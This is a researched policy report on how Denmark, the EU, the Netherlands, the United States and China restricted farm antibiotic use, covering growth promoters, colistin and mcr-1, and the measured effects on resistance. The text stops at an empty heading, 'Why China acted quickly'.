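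Denmark acted because of avoparcin, a growth promoter that was not used to treat people but is closely related to vancomycin. Vancomycin was then one of the last treatments for infections with resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can be dangerous to hospital patients. In 1993 Danish doctors used about 22 kilograms of vancomycin, while farmers used 19,472 kilograms of avoparcin, almost 900 times as much. Microbiologists found that healthy pigs and poultry carried enterococci resistant to both drugs. Farmers voluntarily stopped using avoparcin, and the government banned it in 1995.

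Denmark banned virginiamycin in 1998, and by the end of 1999 its farmers had given up the remaining growth promoters. It had also set up a monitoring programme in 1995, so its scientists could see what happened next. In 2001 the microbiologist Frank Aarestrup and colleagues published these results for *Enterococcus faecium*, one of the commonest enterococci:

| Resistance to | Animals | Share resistant before the fall | Share resistant in 2000 |
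|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin | Broilers | 72.7% (1995) | 5.8% |
| Vancomycin | Pigs | about 20% (1995–97) | 6.0% |
| Erythromycin | Broilers | 76.3% (1997) | 12.7% |
| Erythromycin | Pigs | almost 90% (1995–97) | 46.7% |
| Virginiamycin | Broilers | 66.2% (1997) | 33.9% |
| Avilamycin | Broilers | 77.4% (1996) | 4.8% |

Vancomycin resistance in bacteria from pigs hardly changed for two years after the avoparcin ban. Aarestrup and colleagues found that the resistance gene was linked to a gene for resistance to erythromycin and the related drug tylosin, which pig farmers were still using as a growth promoter. Tylosin therefore kept selecting for vancomycin-resistant bacteria, and resistance fell only when farmers cut back on tylosin in 1998 and 1999. Anderson had warned about the same effect in the 1960s.

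Denmark's ban cost farmers less than many had feared. A WHO panel reviewed it in 2002 and, according to *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics*, found a small effect on pig production and no harm to poultry. The panel estimated that the ban raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1 percent. Newly weaned piglets suffered most, with more diarrhoea and slower growth. Chickens needed slightly more feed, but farmers saved roughly enough on growth promoters to cover it.

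Treating the sick piglets offset part of the gain. Danish monitoring figures show that therapeutic (prescribed) use in animals roughly doubled, from 48 tonnes in 1996 to 94 tonnes in 2001, while growth promoter use fell from 116 tonnes in 1994 to zero. The size of the offset depends on the starting year, because therapeutic use had also been about 90 tonnes in 1994, before the government limited vets' profits from selling medicines. Total use fell by 54 percent between 1994 and 2001, so the rise in prescribing fell far short of replacing growth promoters. Prescribing kept rising for most of the following decade as the pig industry grew. In 2010 the government began issuing "yellow cards" that required farms using about twice the average amount to cut back.

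### Acting before the proof was complete

Bans in two member states were awkward for the EU because meat and feed move freely between its members. When Sweden joined in 1995, it had to produce scientific evidence to keep its ban, and it campaigned for other members to adopt one. The EU banned avoparcin in 1997. In December 1998, its governments voted to withdraw virginiamycin, tylosin, spiramycin and zinc bacitracin from mid-1999. Industry protested, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition did not support the decision.

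Part of the explanation is political. In 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Few ministers wanted to risk waiting for proof again. Kirchhelle finds that the crisis helped the Swedish campaign, which also won over consumer groups and medical experts.

There was also a reasonable argument for acting early. Scientists had shown that growth promoters select for resistance in animals and that resistant bacteria and their genes can reach people, but they had not shown how many human infections resulted. Waiting for that number could have meant acting too late to reverse the resistance. If the ban turned out to be unnecessary, meat would have cost slightly more, and governments could have lifted the ban.

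Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The company stressed that nobody had proved a danger to people and that the scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The central issue in the case was the precautionary principle, under which governments may restrict a product while the science remains uncertain.

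The court rejected Pfizer's claim in September 2002. It held that the EU could ban a product before the risk was fully apparent or harm had occurred, but not on mere conjecture. Governments first had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could then depart from their scientific advisers' conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. The court found that they had done so, partly by relying on findings in the committee's own report and on other expert studies. It also found the ban proportionate, because farmers could raise animals without growth promoters. The judgment gave governments considerable freedom, but the argument for a ban was unusually strong here because the product was dispensable and the biological mechanism was well understood, and it would be harder to make for a drug that sick animals need.

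### Growth promotion under another name

In 2003 the EU voted to end all remaining use of antibiotics as growth promoters by 2006. But it dropped a plan to phase out coccidiostats, which control a common poultry parasite and include some antibiotics. Much more important, vets could still prescribe antibiotics to prevent disease in whole herds and flocks.

The bans left room for relabelling. Before a ban, a farmer might have fed piglets a low dose of an antibiotic to make them grow. Afterwards, a vet could prescribe the same drug, usually at a higher dose, to prevent diarrhoea after weaning. Healthier piglets also grow faster, so the farmer got much the same benefit, and an inspector who found the drug in the feed could not tell why it was there. Nunan (2026), in *AMR Awareness Week*, argues that many European countries exchanged one use for the other because the animals' living conditions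 had not changed much. Nunan has long campaigned against routine antibiotic use, but Kirchhelle, a historian, reaches a similar conclusion about Britain after 1971 and Europe after 2006.

Even where total antibiotic use stayed the same, the bans improved oversight. A prescription creates a record and involves someone who can refuse, whereas farmers had bought growth promoters without either. But the change also meant that penicillins and tetracyclines, which are medically important because doctors use the same classes, could replace growth promoters that had little or no role in medicine.

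EU rules in force since January 2022 were meant to close this gap. They forbid routine antibiotic use and any use that makes up for poor hygiene, husbandry or farm management. Farmers may use antibiotics preventively only in exceptional cases, for an individual animal at very high risk of a serious infection. Vets may order treatment for a whole group once some of its animals are ill, if the disease is likely to spread and no suitable alternative exists. Nunan sees little evidence that governments are enforcing the rules properly. An inspector now has to judge whether an outbreak would have happened on a better-run farm, which is harder than checking for a banned drug.

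The EU has meanwhile extended its growth-promotion ban to imports, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1189* (2026) and related laws.

### European sales and the Dutch targets

Veterinary antibiotic sales in Europe fell by about half over the 12 years of the EU's first monitoring project, according to the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe's *What gets measures gets managed* (2025). Most of that decline came after 2010, when growth promoters were already illegal, so it reflects cuts in prescribed use, which the earlier bans had barely affected.

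The decline has since stalled. The European Medicines Agency's *European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025) measures sales in milligrams per kilogram of livestock, using a standard estimate of the animals' weight. EU sales fell 24.3 percent between 2018 and 2024, from 118.3 milligrams to 89.6, but they reached their lowest point in 2022 and rose in each of the next two years. The EU aims to reach 59.2 milligrams by 2030, which would take a further cut of about a third from the 2024 level, or nearly 7 percent a year. The agency's *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), published in December, also reports a recent increase in sales. Sales have risen slightly in Britain too, but FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) shows that the country has kept most of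 its earlier reduction.

Some of the remaining use looks avoidable. Using another estimate of animal weight, the agency found that 2024 sales ranged from 1.8 milligrams per kilogram in the lowest country to 112.9 in the highest. Differences in the kinds of animals countries raise explain some of this sixtyfold gap, but probably not all of it. Products intended mainly for group treatment, such as medicated feed and solutions for drinking water, made up 86 percent of sales. Vets use these products to treat sick flocks as well as to prevent disease, so the figure does not measure preventive use alone.

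Sales figures also don't show which farms are responsible, and the Netherlands showed what a government can do with that information. Dutch farms were among Europe's heavier users of antibiotics, even though Dutch doctors prescribed them sparingly. Rising prescriptions for farm animals had largely cancelled out the benefit of the growth-promoter bans. Alarm grew after researchers found that many pigs carried MRSA and that farmers were catching it from them. The government then set targets for cutting sales from their 2009 level by 20 percent by 2011, 50 percent by 2013 and 70 percent by 2015.

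Each farm had to work with a single vet, who recorded every antibiotic delivered. A new independent institute used these records to calculate how many days a year an average animal on the farm was under treatment, and compared the result with a benchmark for farms of the same type. Farmers above the benchmark had to work out improvements with their vet. The institute later compared vets' prescribing as well.

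Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics had fallen by about half by 2012, a year ahead of the second target. The third target was a 70 percent cut from the 2009 level by 2015. Sales were down 58 percent that year and did not reach the target until the early 2020s. Even so, this is one of the largest national reductions on record. The benchmark counts treatment days whatever the reason for treatment, so a farmer gains nothing by relabeling growth promotion as disease prevention. It also puts pressure on the farmer and the veterinarian, who decide whether to use the drug.

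### Effects on people

East Germany provided unusually clear evidence that resistance spreads from farms to people. In 1983 its farmers began feeding pigs and poultry nourseothricin, an antibiotic that doctors did not use, so medical prescribing could not have been the original cause of resistance to it. Kirchhelle recounts in *Pharming animals* that over the next seven years microbiologists found previously unknown resistance to the drug first in pigs, then in farm workers, their families and other local people, and eventually in bacteria from urinary infections and diarrhoea.

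Removing a drug from farms can also reduce resistance in people's gut bacteria. After the EU banned avoparcin, Dutch researchers found that the share of healthy people carrying vancomycin-resistant enterococci fell from about 12 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 1999. In a 2017 review for WHO, Tang and colleagues pooled 13 studies of people and found that resistance was 24 percentage points lower where farms had restricted antibiotics. Most of these people worked with animals or lived near them, so the result is weak evidence about the wider population.

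Nobody has shown convincingly that the European bans reduced illness or deaths, although fewer resistant bacteria in healthy people should mean fewer untreatable infections. Denmark had few human infections with vancomycin-resistant enterococci when it banned avoparcin, so the number could not fall much. Danish hospitals had outbreaks of these bacteria long after farmers had stopped using the drug.

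Industry emphasized this uncertainty. In 2003 Casewell and colleagues argued that the bans had harmed animal welfare and increased the use of medically important drugs without any clear benefit to patients. They could also point to the United States, where growth promotion ended later, through voluntary label changes. American farmers had never had permission to use avoparcin, yet vancomycin-resistant enterococci were more common in American hospitals than in European ones.

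The American comparison shows that heavy use of vancomycin in hospitals can cause the problem without farm use, but it doesn't show that farm use is harmless. The objection about animal welfare was fair for Danish piglets in the first years, and Sweden's rules on weaning and space were one way to address it. The setback to production was temporary. Between 1992 and 2008, Danish farmers raised their annual output from about 18 million pigs to 27 million while halving the antibiotics they used per kilogram of pig.

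## Ending growth promotion in the United States by voluntary label changes

Until 2017, American farmers could legally use medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster. The practice ended without a ban when drug companies removed growth promotion from their labels at the government's request. Sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third in a year, stayed roughly level for six years, then rose 16 percent in 2024.

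### The 1977 proposal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves animal drugs, first allowed antibiotics in feed to promote growth in 1951. After Britain published the Swann report, FDA set up its own task force, which concluded in 1972 that low doses in feed favour resistant bacteria and that these can pass from animals to people. FDA then required manufacturers to supply evidence that their products were safe. By 1977 it had decided that the manufacturers had "failed to resolve the basic safety questions", according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014).

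FDA proposed to end all use of penicillin in feed and most low-dose use of tetracyclines, whether for growth or to prevent disease. Its advisory committee had supported the proposal on penicillin but wanted farmers to keep all the permitted uses of tetracyclines. By law, FDA could withdraw a drug that was "not shown to be safe" without proving that the drug had harmed anyone, but the manufacturers were entitled to a hearing first.

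FDA never held a hearing. In 1978 the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set FDA's budget, funded a study by the National Academy of Sciences and hinted that FDA should wait for it. The academy reported in 1980 that existing data could neither prove nor disprove a danger to people, and that the research needed to measure the risk might not be possible. The Senate's appropriations committee nevertheless told FDA in 1981 to wait for more studies. These instructions appeared in committee reports, not in a law, but FDA had good reason to follow them because it depended on Congress for money.

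Industry groups petitioned FDA in 1981 to drop the proposals and approve new uses of antibiotics. FDA refused in 1983, saying it was as concerned as before, but left the proposals on hold. A 1984 study in the Seattle area found similar patterns of resistance in bacteria from patients and from poultry sold in shops. In 1988 the Institute of Medicine found considerable indirect evidence of a hazard but no conclusive direct proof.

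Public-interest groups petitioned FDA in 1999 and 2005 to end these uses, and in 2011 several of them sued the agency for not giving either petition a final answer. FDA then rejected both petitions and withdrew the 1977 proposals. FDA (2011) argued that contested withdrawals were slow and expensive. Removing a class of drugs called nitrofurans had taken nearly 20 years. Removing a single drug, enrofloxacin, from poultry farming had taken almost five years and cost FDA about $3.3 million. The agency preferred voluntary reform but reserved the right to return to formal proceedings if that failed.

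In March 2012 a trial judge ordered FDA to hold the hearings it had proposed in 1977. The law requires FDA to withdraw approval once it "finds" that a drug is not shown to be safe, and the judge held that FDA had already made that finding. The appeals court reversed in July 2014 by two votes to one, holding that only a finding made after a hearing creates the duty. Under that ruling, FDA could doubt a drug's safety for decades without having to act. Chief Judge Katzmann dissented, noting that FDA had never abandoned its 1977 position (*Natural Resources Defense Coun v. United States Food and Drug Ad*, 2014).

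### Changing the labels

FDA approves each animal drug for the uses listed on its label, and farmers may not add a drug to feed for any other purpose. If the manufacturer removes growth promotion from the label, using the drug for that purpose becomes illegal, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reports That 25 of 26 Antibiotic Makers Will Comply* (2014) explains. FDA therefore needed the consent of only 26 companies to change what every livestock farmer in the country could legally do.

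FDA began with Guidance 209, which it issued in draft in 2010 and made final in 2012. The guidance set out two principles: farmers should use medically important antibiotics only to protect animals' health, and only with a vet's involvement. In Guidance 213, completed in December 2013, FDA asked companies to apply both principles within three years to antibiotics given in feed or drinking water. By March 2014, 25 of the 26 companies had agreed. Those 25 accounted for 99.95 percent of the affected sales.

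Companies had changed the labels of all the affected products or taken them off the market by 3 January 2017. The FDA counted 292 product approvals at the start, and companies gave up 84 of them. Of the remaining 208, they moved 93 products given in drinking water to prescription and 115 feed products to the veterinary feed directive, a vet's written order for medicated feed. They removed growth promotion claims from all 31 approvals that had them.

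Guidance 213 put about 96 percent of medically important animal antibiotics under veterinary oversight, according to Today's Veterinary Business. FDA used the same method for the remaining over-the-counter products, such as injections. It published Guidance 263 in June 2021, and two years later FDA (2023) announced that every affected company had switched its products to prescription or withdrawn them.

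Agreeing let the companies keep selling most of the same drugs to prevent disease, so they lost less than they would have if FDA had withdrawn its approval. They also knew that FDA had legal powers it could use against them if they refused. When the 25 companies made their commitments, the court order requiring hearings on penicillin and tetracyclines was still under appeal, and FDA had said it might start new proceedings of its own.

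### What farmers may still do

Farmers may still use medically important antibiotics to treat sick animals, to control a disease spreading through a herd or flock, and to prevent disease in healthy animals. The 1977 proposals would have ended much of the preventive use, but by 2011 FDA generally considered prevention appropriate, especially under a vet's direction. Farmers may also still promote growth with antibiotics that doctors do not use, while the European Union banned all antibiotic growth promoters. Medically important drugs made up only 56 percent of the antibiotics sold for American food animals in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*.

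CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals* reports that nearly 30 percent of the medically important antibiotics used in cattle, pigs and poultry have at least one approved use with no time limit. Cattle may receive tylosin for up to 100 days to prevent liver abscesses. Tylosin prolonged vancomycin resistance in Danish pigs, and it also selects for resistance to related drugs that doctors prescribe.

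In February 2026, FDA (2026) published Guidance 273, which again asks companies to change labels voluntarily, this time by adding time limits to more than 100 feed drugs within about three years. The Animal Health Institute, which represents drug manufacturers, welcomed the policy in its *Statement from AHI on the Final Guidance*. Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, a group that campaigns against routine antibiotic use, expects little effect because he thinks companies will base the limits on what the animals need, without considering resistance in people. His group and its allies wanted a standard maximum of 21 days unless a company could justify longer use.

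### Sales since 2015

Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals peaked at about 9.7 million kilograms in 2015. They fell to 8.4 million in 2016, before the new labels took effect, and to 5.6 million in 2017. They then stayed close to 6 million until 2023, when they were 37 percent below the peak. In 2024 they rose to 7.1 million, 27 percent below the peak, according to FDA. As of early December 2026, FDA had not published figures for 2025.

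Measuring from 2015 makes the reduction look large. The National Chicken Council, an industry body, noted that sales in 2017 were 28 percent below those in 2009, the first year with data. Sales then rose 28 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications*, an analysis by an environmental advocacy group. Sales in 2024 were therefore only about 8 percent lower than in 2009.

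Sales of products approved for growth promotion fell from 5.77 million kilograms to zero in 2017, according to FDA Law Blog's *Report on Antimicrobial Drugs for Sale in Food-Producing Animals* (2018), but this figure overstates the change. Many of these products were also approved for preventing or treating disease, and they stayed on the market with the growth claims removed from their labels. Total sales fell by only 2.8 million kilograms, so sales of products without growth claims must have more than doubled. FDA cannot tell from sales data how much of this was still used to promote growth.

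### The rise in 2024

Sales rose for every major kind of animal in 2024. The first two columns of figures below come from CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year* and Food Animal Concerns Trust's *Use of antibiotics in the U.S. Meat Industry Skyrocketed Last Year*. The last column comes from Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an advocacy group's analysis of FDA data.

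| Animals | Share of 2024 sales | Change in sales, 2023–24 | Change in sales per kilogram of animal, 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43% | +13% | −13% |
| Cattle | 41% | +16% | −17% |
| Turkeys | 11% | +25% | +14% |
| Chickens | 4% | +79% | −55% |

The poultry industry mainly blames avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus that leaves birds vulnerable to bacterial infections. Farmers use antibiotics against those infections. Roach doubts that the virus could account for such a large increase in antibiotics for chickens. Even if it did, it wouldn't explain the increase for pigs and cattle, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the extra kilograms.

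The country did not produce much more meat either. EWG puts the increase at less than 1 percent. Cattle numbers had fallen for three years, so each animal received more antibiotics on average. Advocacy groups blame crowded housing and the lack of limits on preventive use. FDA mentions changes in animal health, animal numbers and farming practices as general reasons why sales fluctuate, but has not said which mattered in 2024.

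Turkeys are the most worrying case. Antibiotic sales per kilogram of turkey rose 33 percent in 2024 alone, to the highest level in FDA's records. Farm Forward argues that breeding for rapid growth, crowding and poor litter make the birds more vulnerable to disease. British turkey producers have dealt with the same virus since the 1980s, yet they cut antibiotic use by 82 percent between 2014 and 2024. The virus may explain why American turkeys needed more treatment in a particular year, but the British record suggests that farmers can keep antibiotic use low despite it.

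### Chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever"

Chicken companies went further than the FDA asked because their customers wanted it. Food Dive described growing sales of antibiotic-free meat as a strong incentive to use fewer drugs. Restaurant chains buy enough chicken to set conditions for their suppliers. In 2014 the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A promised that within five years it would serve only chicken raised without any antibiotics. By 2017 Perdue and Tyson, two of the largest producers, had adopted the same "no antibiotics ever" standard for their main retail brands.

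The standard suited chicken better than beef or pork. A chicken company usually controls its birds from the hatchery to the slaughterhouse, and they live for only a few weeks. Cattle may have several owners before slaughter, any of whom might give them antibiotics. The standard also ruled out preventive and therapeutic use, which the new drug labels still allowed. If a flock fell ill, the farmer could treat it, but the company then had to sell the meat without the claim.

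Sales of medically important antibiotics for chickens fell 47 percent between 2016 and 2017. By 2023, sales per kilogram of chicken were about 75 percent below their 2016 level. The label changes contributed too, but they also applied to pigs and cattle, whose producers made far fewer such promises and reduced antibiotic use much less.

Tyson dropped the "no antibiotics ever" standard in 2023, and Chick-fil-A followed in 2024. Both replaced it with a promise to avoid antibiotics important to human medicine. The new promise allows ionophores, which control a common intestinal parasite in poultry. Doctors do not use ionophores, but American regulators class them as antibiotics, so the old standard had excluded them and made it harder to keep flocks healthy. Chick-fil-A said it was concerned about getting enough chicken of the quality it wanted. Tyson said the drugs it would now allow did not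 matter for treating people.

The new promises still rule out the drugs counted in FDA's sales figures, so they do not by themselves explain the 79 percent jump in 2024. But they show how easily a company can revise a commitment it made to attract customers. No regulator had to approve the change, and a competitor that kept the stricter standard would bear the extra cost.

### Speed and staying power

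The voluntary approach was faster than the hearings FDA feared. Companies changed the labels of all the affected feed and water products within about three years of the final guidance, while the enrofloxacin case had taken almost five years for one drug in poultry. But slow litigation does not explain why farmers could use penicillin and tetracyclines to promote growth for 40 years after 1977, because FDA never started the hearings. At first congressional committees told it to wait, and later it chose another approach. If it had begun in 1977, even a process as slow as the nitrofuran case would have finished before 2000.

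FDA also got the companies to agree by asking them for less. They gave up growth-promotion claims on their labels but kept the preventive uses, which let farmers go on buying the same drugs. Tetracyclines and penicillins, which FDA tried to restrict in 1977, still made up about 76 percent of sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals in 2024.

Critics argue that the gains could not last without targets for reducing use. The record so far supports them only in part. Growth claims have not returned to the labels, and nearly two-thirds of the fall in sales from the 2015 peak remained in 2024. Sales also stayed fairly level for six years without targets, so the lack of targets doesn't explain the timing of the later rise. But without targets, no farm or company had missed an official goal when sales rose.

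The lack of data is a more serious weakness. Drug companies report their sales to FDA, but FDA has only pilot projects and voluntary schemes for tracking how farms use the drugs. It therefore cannot identify the heaviest users, as the Dutch authorities can, or establish how much of the 2024 increase went to healthy animals. In June 2026 a coalition of 65 groups petitioned FDA to collect better data, set reduction targets and withdraw approval for preventive use, but FDA had not responded by 21 October. The petition, described in *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026), also cites a government survey in which more than half of American feedlots reported using no antibiotics in feed.

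## China's ban on colistin in animal feed

In April 2017 China banned colistin as a growth promoter, about eighteen months after Chinese scientists reported a new form of resistance to the drug. The United States took 40 years to stop farmers from using penicillin and tetracyclines to promote growth. China's ban covered only one drug, but researchers measured resistance in animals and people before and after it, a comparison that few other restrictions on farm antibiotics allow.

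### A drug that medicine wanted back

Scientists first isolated colistin in 1949. It was so toxic to patients that doctors largely gave it up, and farmers used it instead. Carbapenems were the last reliable drugs without serious side effects for many hospital infections, but in the mid-2000s, bacteria that resist them began to spread around the world. Doctors returned to colistin because often nothing else worked. By then, according to National Geographic's *Last-Ditch Drug Resistance*, they had in effect given the drug to agriculture.

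European farmers used a lot of colistin too. The EU's growth-promoter ban still allowed them to give it to healthy animals to prevent disease, and its class was then the fifth best-selling among animal antibiotics in Europe. Earlier restrictions on drugs that doctors needed had encouraged vets to rely more on drugs, such as colistin, that seemed unnecessary for treating people.

Some bacteria already resisted colistin, but through chromosomal mutations, which a cell passes only to its descendants. These mutations often slowed growth, and the resistance was often unstable. A resistance gene on a plasmid would be more dangerous because it could spread between strains and species. If a strain that already resisted carbapenems acquired such a gene, doctors might have no drug left to treat it.

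### The discovery of mcr-1

In November 2015, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported the first known plasmid-borne gene for colistin resistance in *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings*. Routine monitoring had shown a large increase in colistin resistance in *E. coli* from Chinese farm animals. Mutations rarely make *E. coli* resistant to colistin, so the researchers suspected a plasmid. They mixed a resistant strain from a pig on an intensive farm in Shanghai with susceptible *E. coli*. Between one in a thousand and one in ten of the susceptible cells acquired the resistance, and stopping their growth then took 16 times as much colistin.

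The researchers traced the effect to a single gene, which they named mcr-1. The gene encodes an enzyme that alters the bacterium's outer membrane so that colistin binds to it less well. In infected mice, colistin reduced the number of bacteria more than a thousandfold when the strain lacked the gene, but only a little over tenfold when the same strain carried it.

They then looked for mcr-1 in bacteria collected between 2011 and 2014.

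| Source | Samples | Samples with mcr-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs at slaughter | 804 | 166 (21%) |
| Raw pork and chicken from shops and markets | 523 | 78 (15%) |
| Hospital patients with infections | 1,322 | 16 (1%) |

The pigs came from two slaughterhouses, the meat from one city and the patients from two hospitals, so the figures are not national estimates. But the gene was far more common in animals than in patients, and Chinese doctors had rarely prescribed colistin. Liu and colleagues concluded that the resistance had probably begun on farms and spread to people. Similar reasoning applied to avoparcin in Denmark and nourseothricin in East Germany, where medical use was also too small to be a likely cause.

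Once they knew the gene's sequence, scientists elsewhere could search their stored bacteria for it. They soon found it in Denmark and then England, and National Geographic put the count at ten countries shortly afterwards. *Diversified mcr-1-Harbouring Plasmid Reservoirs Confer Resistance to Colistin in Human Gut Microbiota* raised the count to at least 16, seven in Asia and nine in Europe. By 2020 it had passed 50, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020).

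The count rose this quickly partly because the gene had long gone unnoticed. Infectious Disease News' *Researchers warn of mcr-1 spread as China OKs colistin use in humans* (2017) describes a search of older Chinese samples that found mcr-1 in three *E. coli* from the 1980s, when farmers began using colistin. The gene did not appear again until 2004. Colistin became a common feed additive in China only in 2009, according to *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*, so the gene probably existed for decades before heavy use of the drug made it common.

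### From one drug to all growth promoters

The Chinese government began reviewing colistin soon after the discovery of mcr-1. Timothy Walsh, a British microbiologist on the team that found the gene, hoped for a decision within a couple of weeks, but it took several months. The agriculture ministry assessed the drug's safety under its existing rules for animal medicines and decided to end its use as a growth promoter, as FAO's *Announcement No. 2428 of the Ministry of Agriculture* records. Farmers began using less in November 2016, and the full ban took effect on 30 April 2017.

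The ministry had recently used the same powers against other drugs. In 2015, before the discovery of mcr-1, it ordered manufacturers to stop making four antibiotics for food animals by the end of that year but allowed existing stocks to be sold and used for one more year, according to a translation from the US food inspection service (USDA FSIS, 2021). All four are fluoroquinolones, a class that doctors also use.

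In July 2019 China's Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs extended the colistin policy to every growth promoter except traditional Chinese medicines. Its *中华人民共和国农业农村部公告 第194号* (2019), or Announcement No. 194, required drug companies to stop making and importing the products from 1 January 2020 and feed mills to stop adding them to commercial feed from 1 July. Farmers could use up existing feed until the end of the year.

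Some of the products also had approval for preventing or treating disease. For these, the ministry removed only growth promotion from the approved uses, much as the FDA had done in the United States. As under the American and early European bans, use for growth promotion could therefore continue if it was relabelled as disease prevention or treatment.

### Resistance before and after the ban

In the main evaluation, *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli* (2020), Wang, Xu and colleagues combined industry figures and national monitoring data with their own samples from farms and hospitals.

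| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Production of colistin premix | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
| Sales of colistin premix | $71.5 million (2015) | $8.0 million (2018) |
| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
| Healthy people carrying *E. coli* with mcr-1 | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |
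| Share of *E. coli* infections in hospitals that resisted colistin | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) |

Premix is a feed ingredient that contains colistin and other material, so the tonnages overstate the amount of the drug. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that farms worldwide would need only about 12,000 tonnes of colistin in 2015, less than half the weight of the premix China made that year. *Bacterial resistance findings prompts China ban on animal feed antibiotic*, an account by UKRI, the British funder of some of the research, credits the ban with removing more than 24,000 tonnes of colistin from Chinese farming. That figure is the fall in premix, and the fall in the drug itself must have been much smaller. Still, premix production fell by 91 percent.

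Resistance fell most in animals. Among people, the share carrying mcr-1 more than halved, but resistance in hospital infections, which matter most to patients, fell only from 1.7 to 1.3 percent.

*Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) uses 13,630 stool samples to track the gene month by month, which shows when changes began better than a comparison of two periods would. Fewer than 3 percent of patients carried mcr-1 before late 2013. The share then rose, climbed steeply from 2015 and peaked in October 2016. It began to fall in November, when farmers were starting to cut back on colistin, and dropped sharply after the full ban. From August 2018 it averaged 5.3 percent, still above the level of 2011–2013.

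Mcr-1 followed a similar course in *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* covers 5,354 *Salmonella* samples from patients with diarrhoea in Guangdong province. Mcr-1 first appeared in these samples in 2012, spread quickly from 2013 to 2016 and declined sharply from 2017.

### What else could explain the fall

The ban applied to the whole of mainland China, so researchers could not compare provinces with and without it. Anything else that changed around 2016 could have contributed to the decline in resistance. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that the gene slows bacterial growth enough to limit its own spread. Resistance was also near its peak just before the ban, so some decline might have followed anyway.

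The withdrawal of the four fluoroquinolones is another possible cause of the decline. Farmers had to stop using them by the end of 2016, just as mcr-1 began to decline. Bacteria with mcr-1 often resist several other drugs, and a study of two Chinese hospitals found that patients who had taken fluoroquinolones were more likely to have infections with the gene. Withdrawing fluoroquinolones could therefore have reduced colistin resistance, as ending the use of tylosin reduced vancomycin resistance in Danish pigs.

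Results also varied within China. CIDRAP reports that colistin resistance in chickens did not fall in five provinces, and that resistance in *E. coli* from people rose in twelve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because farmers still treat animals with colistin and hospitals increasingly use it.

The ban fits the evidence better than any of these explanations. Resistance fell in pigs, chickens, healthy people and patients, and in two kinds of bacteria, soon after farmers stopped using most of their colistin. The monthly record strengthens the case because the decline began with the first cuts and became steeper with the full ban. But Shen and colleagues go too far in saying the effect reached people within a month, because they smoothed their data over three months, which blurs the date of any change.

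In 2015 Liu and colleagues predicted that bacteria would keep mcr-1 plasmids whether or not farmers used colistin, because the plasmid from the Shanghai pig survived 14 days in the laboratory without the drug. That experiment was too short to show how common the gene would remain over several years on farms.

### Whether mcr-1 persists

The *mcr-1* gene has become less common but has not disappeared. Mei, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Low prevalence of mcr-1 in Escherichia coli from food-producing animals*, found it in 13 of 1,403 *E. coli* isolates (0.9 percent) from Chinese animals and meat sampled in 2019 and 2020. They could have missed some cases because they tested only one isolate per sample and did not first use colistin to select resistant bacteria. In seven of the 13, the plasmid carrying the gene could still pass to other bacteria.

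More recent figures from poultry are higher. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular epidemiology and pathogenic potential of mcr-1-positive Escherichia coli*, tested 591 *E. coli* collected in Jiangxi province between 2020 and 2024 and found the gene in 5.2 percent of those from sick birds and 3.0 percent of those from healthy ones. These rates are close to the 5 percent of chicken samples with colistin resistance in 2017–18, so the decline may have levelled off, although the studies measured different things in different places. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector*, which pools many Chinese studies, found a smaller fall than Wang and colleagues did, from nearly a fifth of poultry *E. coli* before the ban to about an eighth between 2017 and 2023.

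Two findings from Jiangxi help explain why the gene might persist. In about a third of the bacteria with mcr-1, the gene had moved from a plasmid into the chromosome, so the cell could no longer lose it by losing a plasmid. All the bacteria with mcr-1 also resisted several other antibiotics, and any of those drugs could favour them even without colistin. On a Thai pig farm that stopped using colistin, bacteria with mcr genes declined only gradually over three and a half years, and *Longitudinal Monitoring Reveals Persistence of Colistin-Resistant Escherichia coli on a Pig Farm* suggests other antibiotics as a reason. More reassuringly, every Jiangxi strain with mcr-1 was still susceptible to meropenem, a carbapenem.

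Withdrawing colistin also did little to reduce resistance to other drugs. *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* tracked many resistance genes on the same farm and found limited effects on those unrelated to colistin.

### Why China acted quickly

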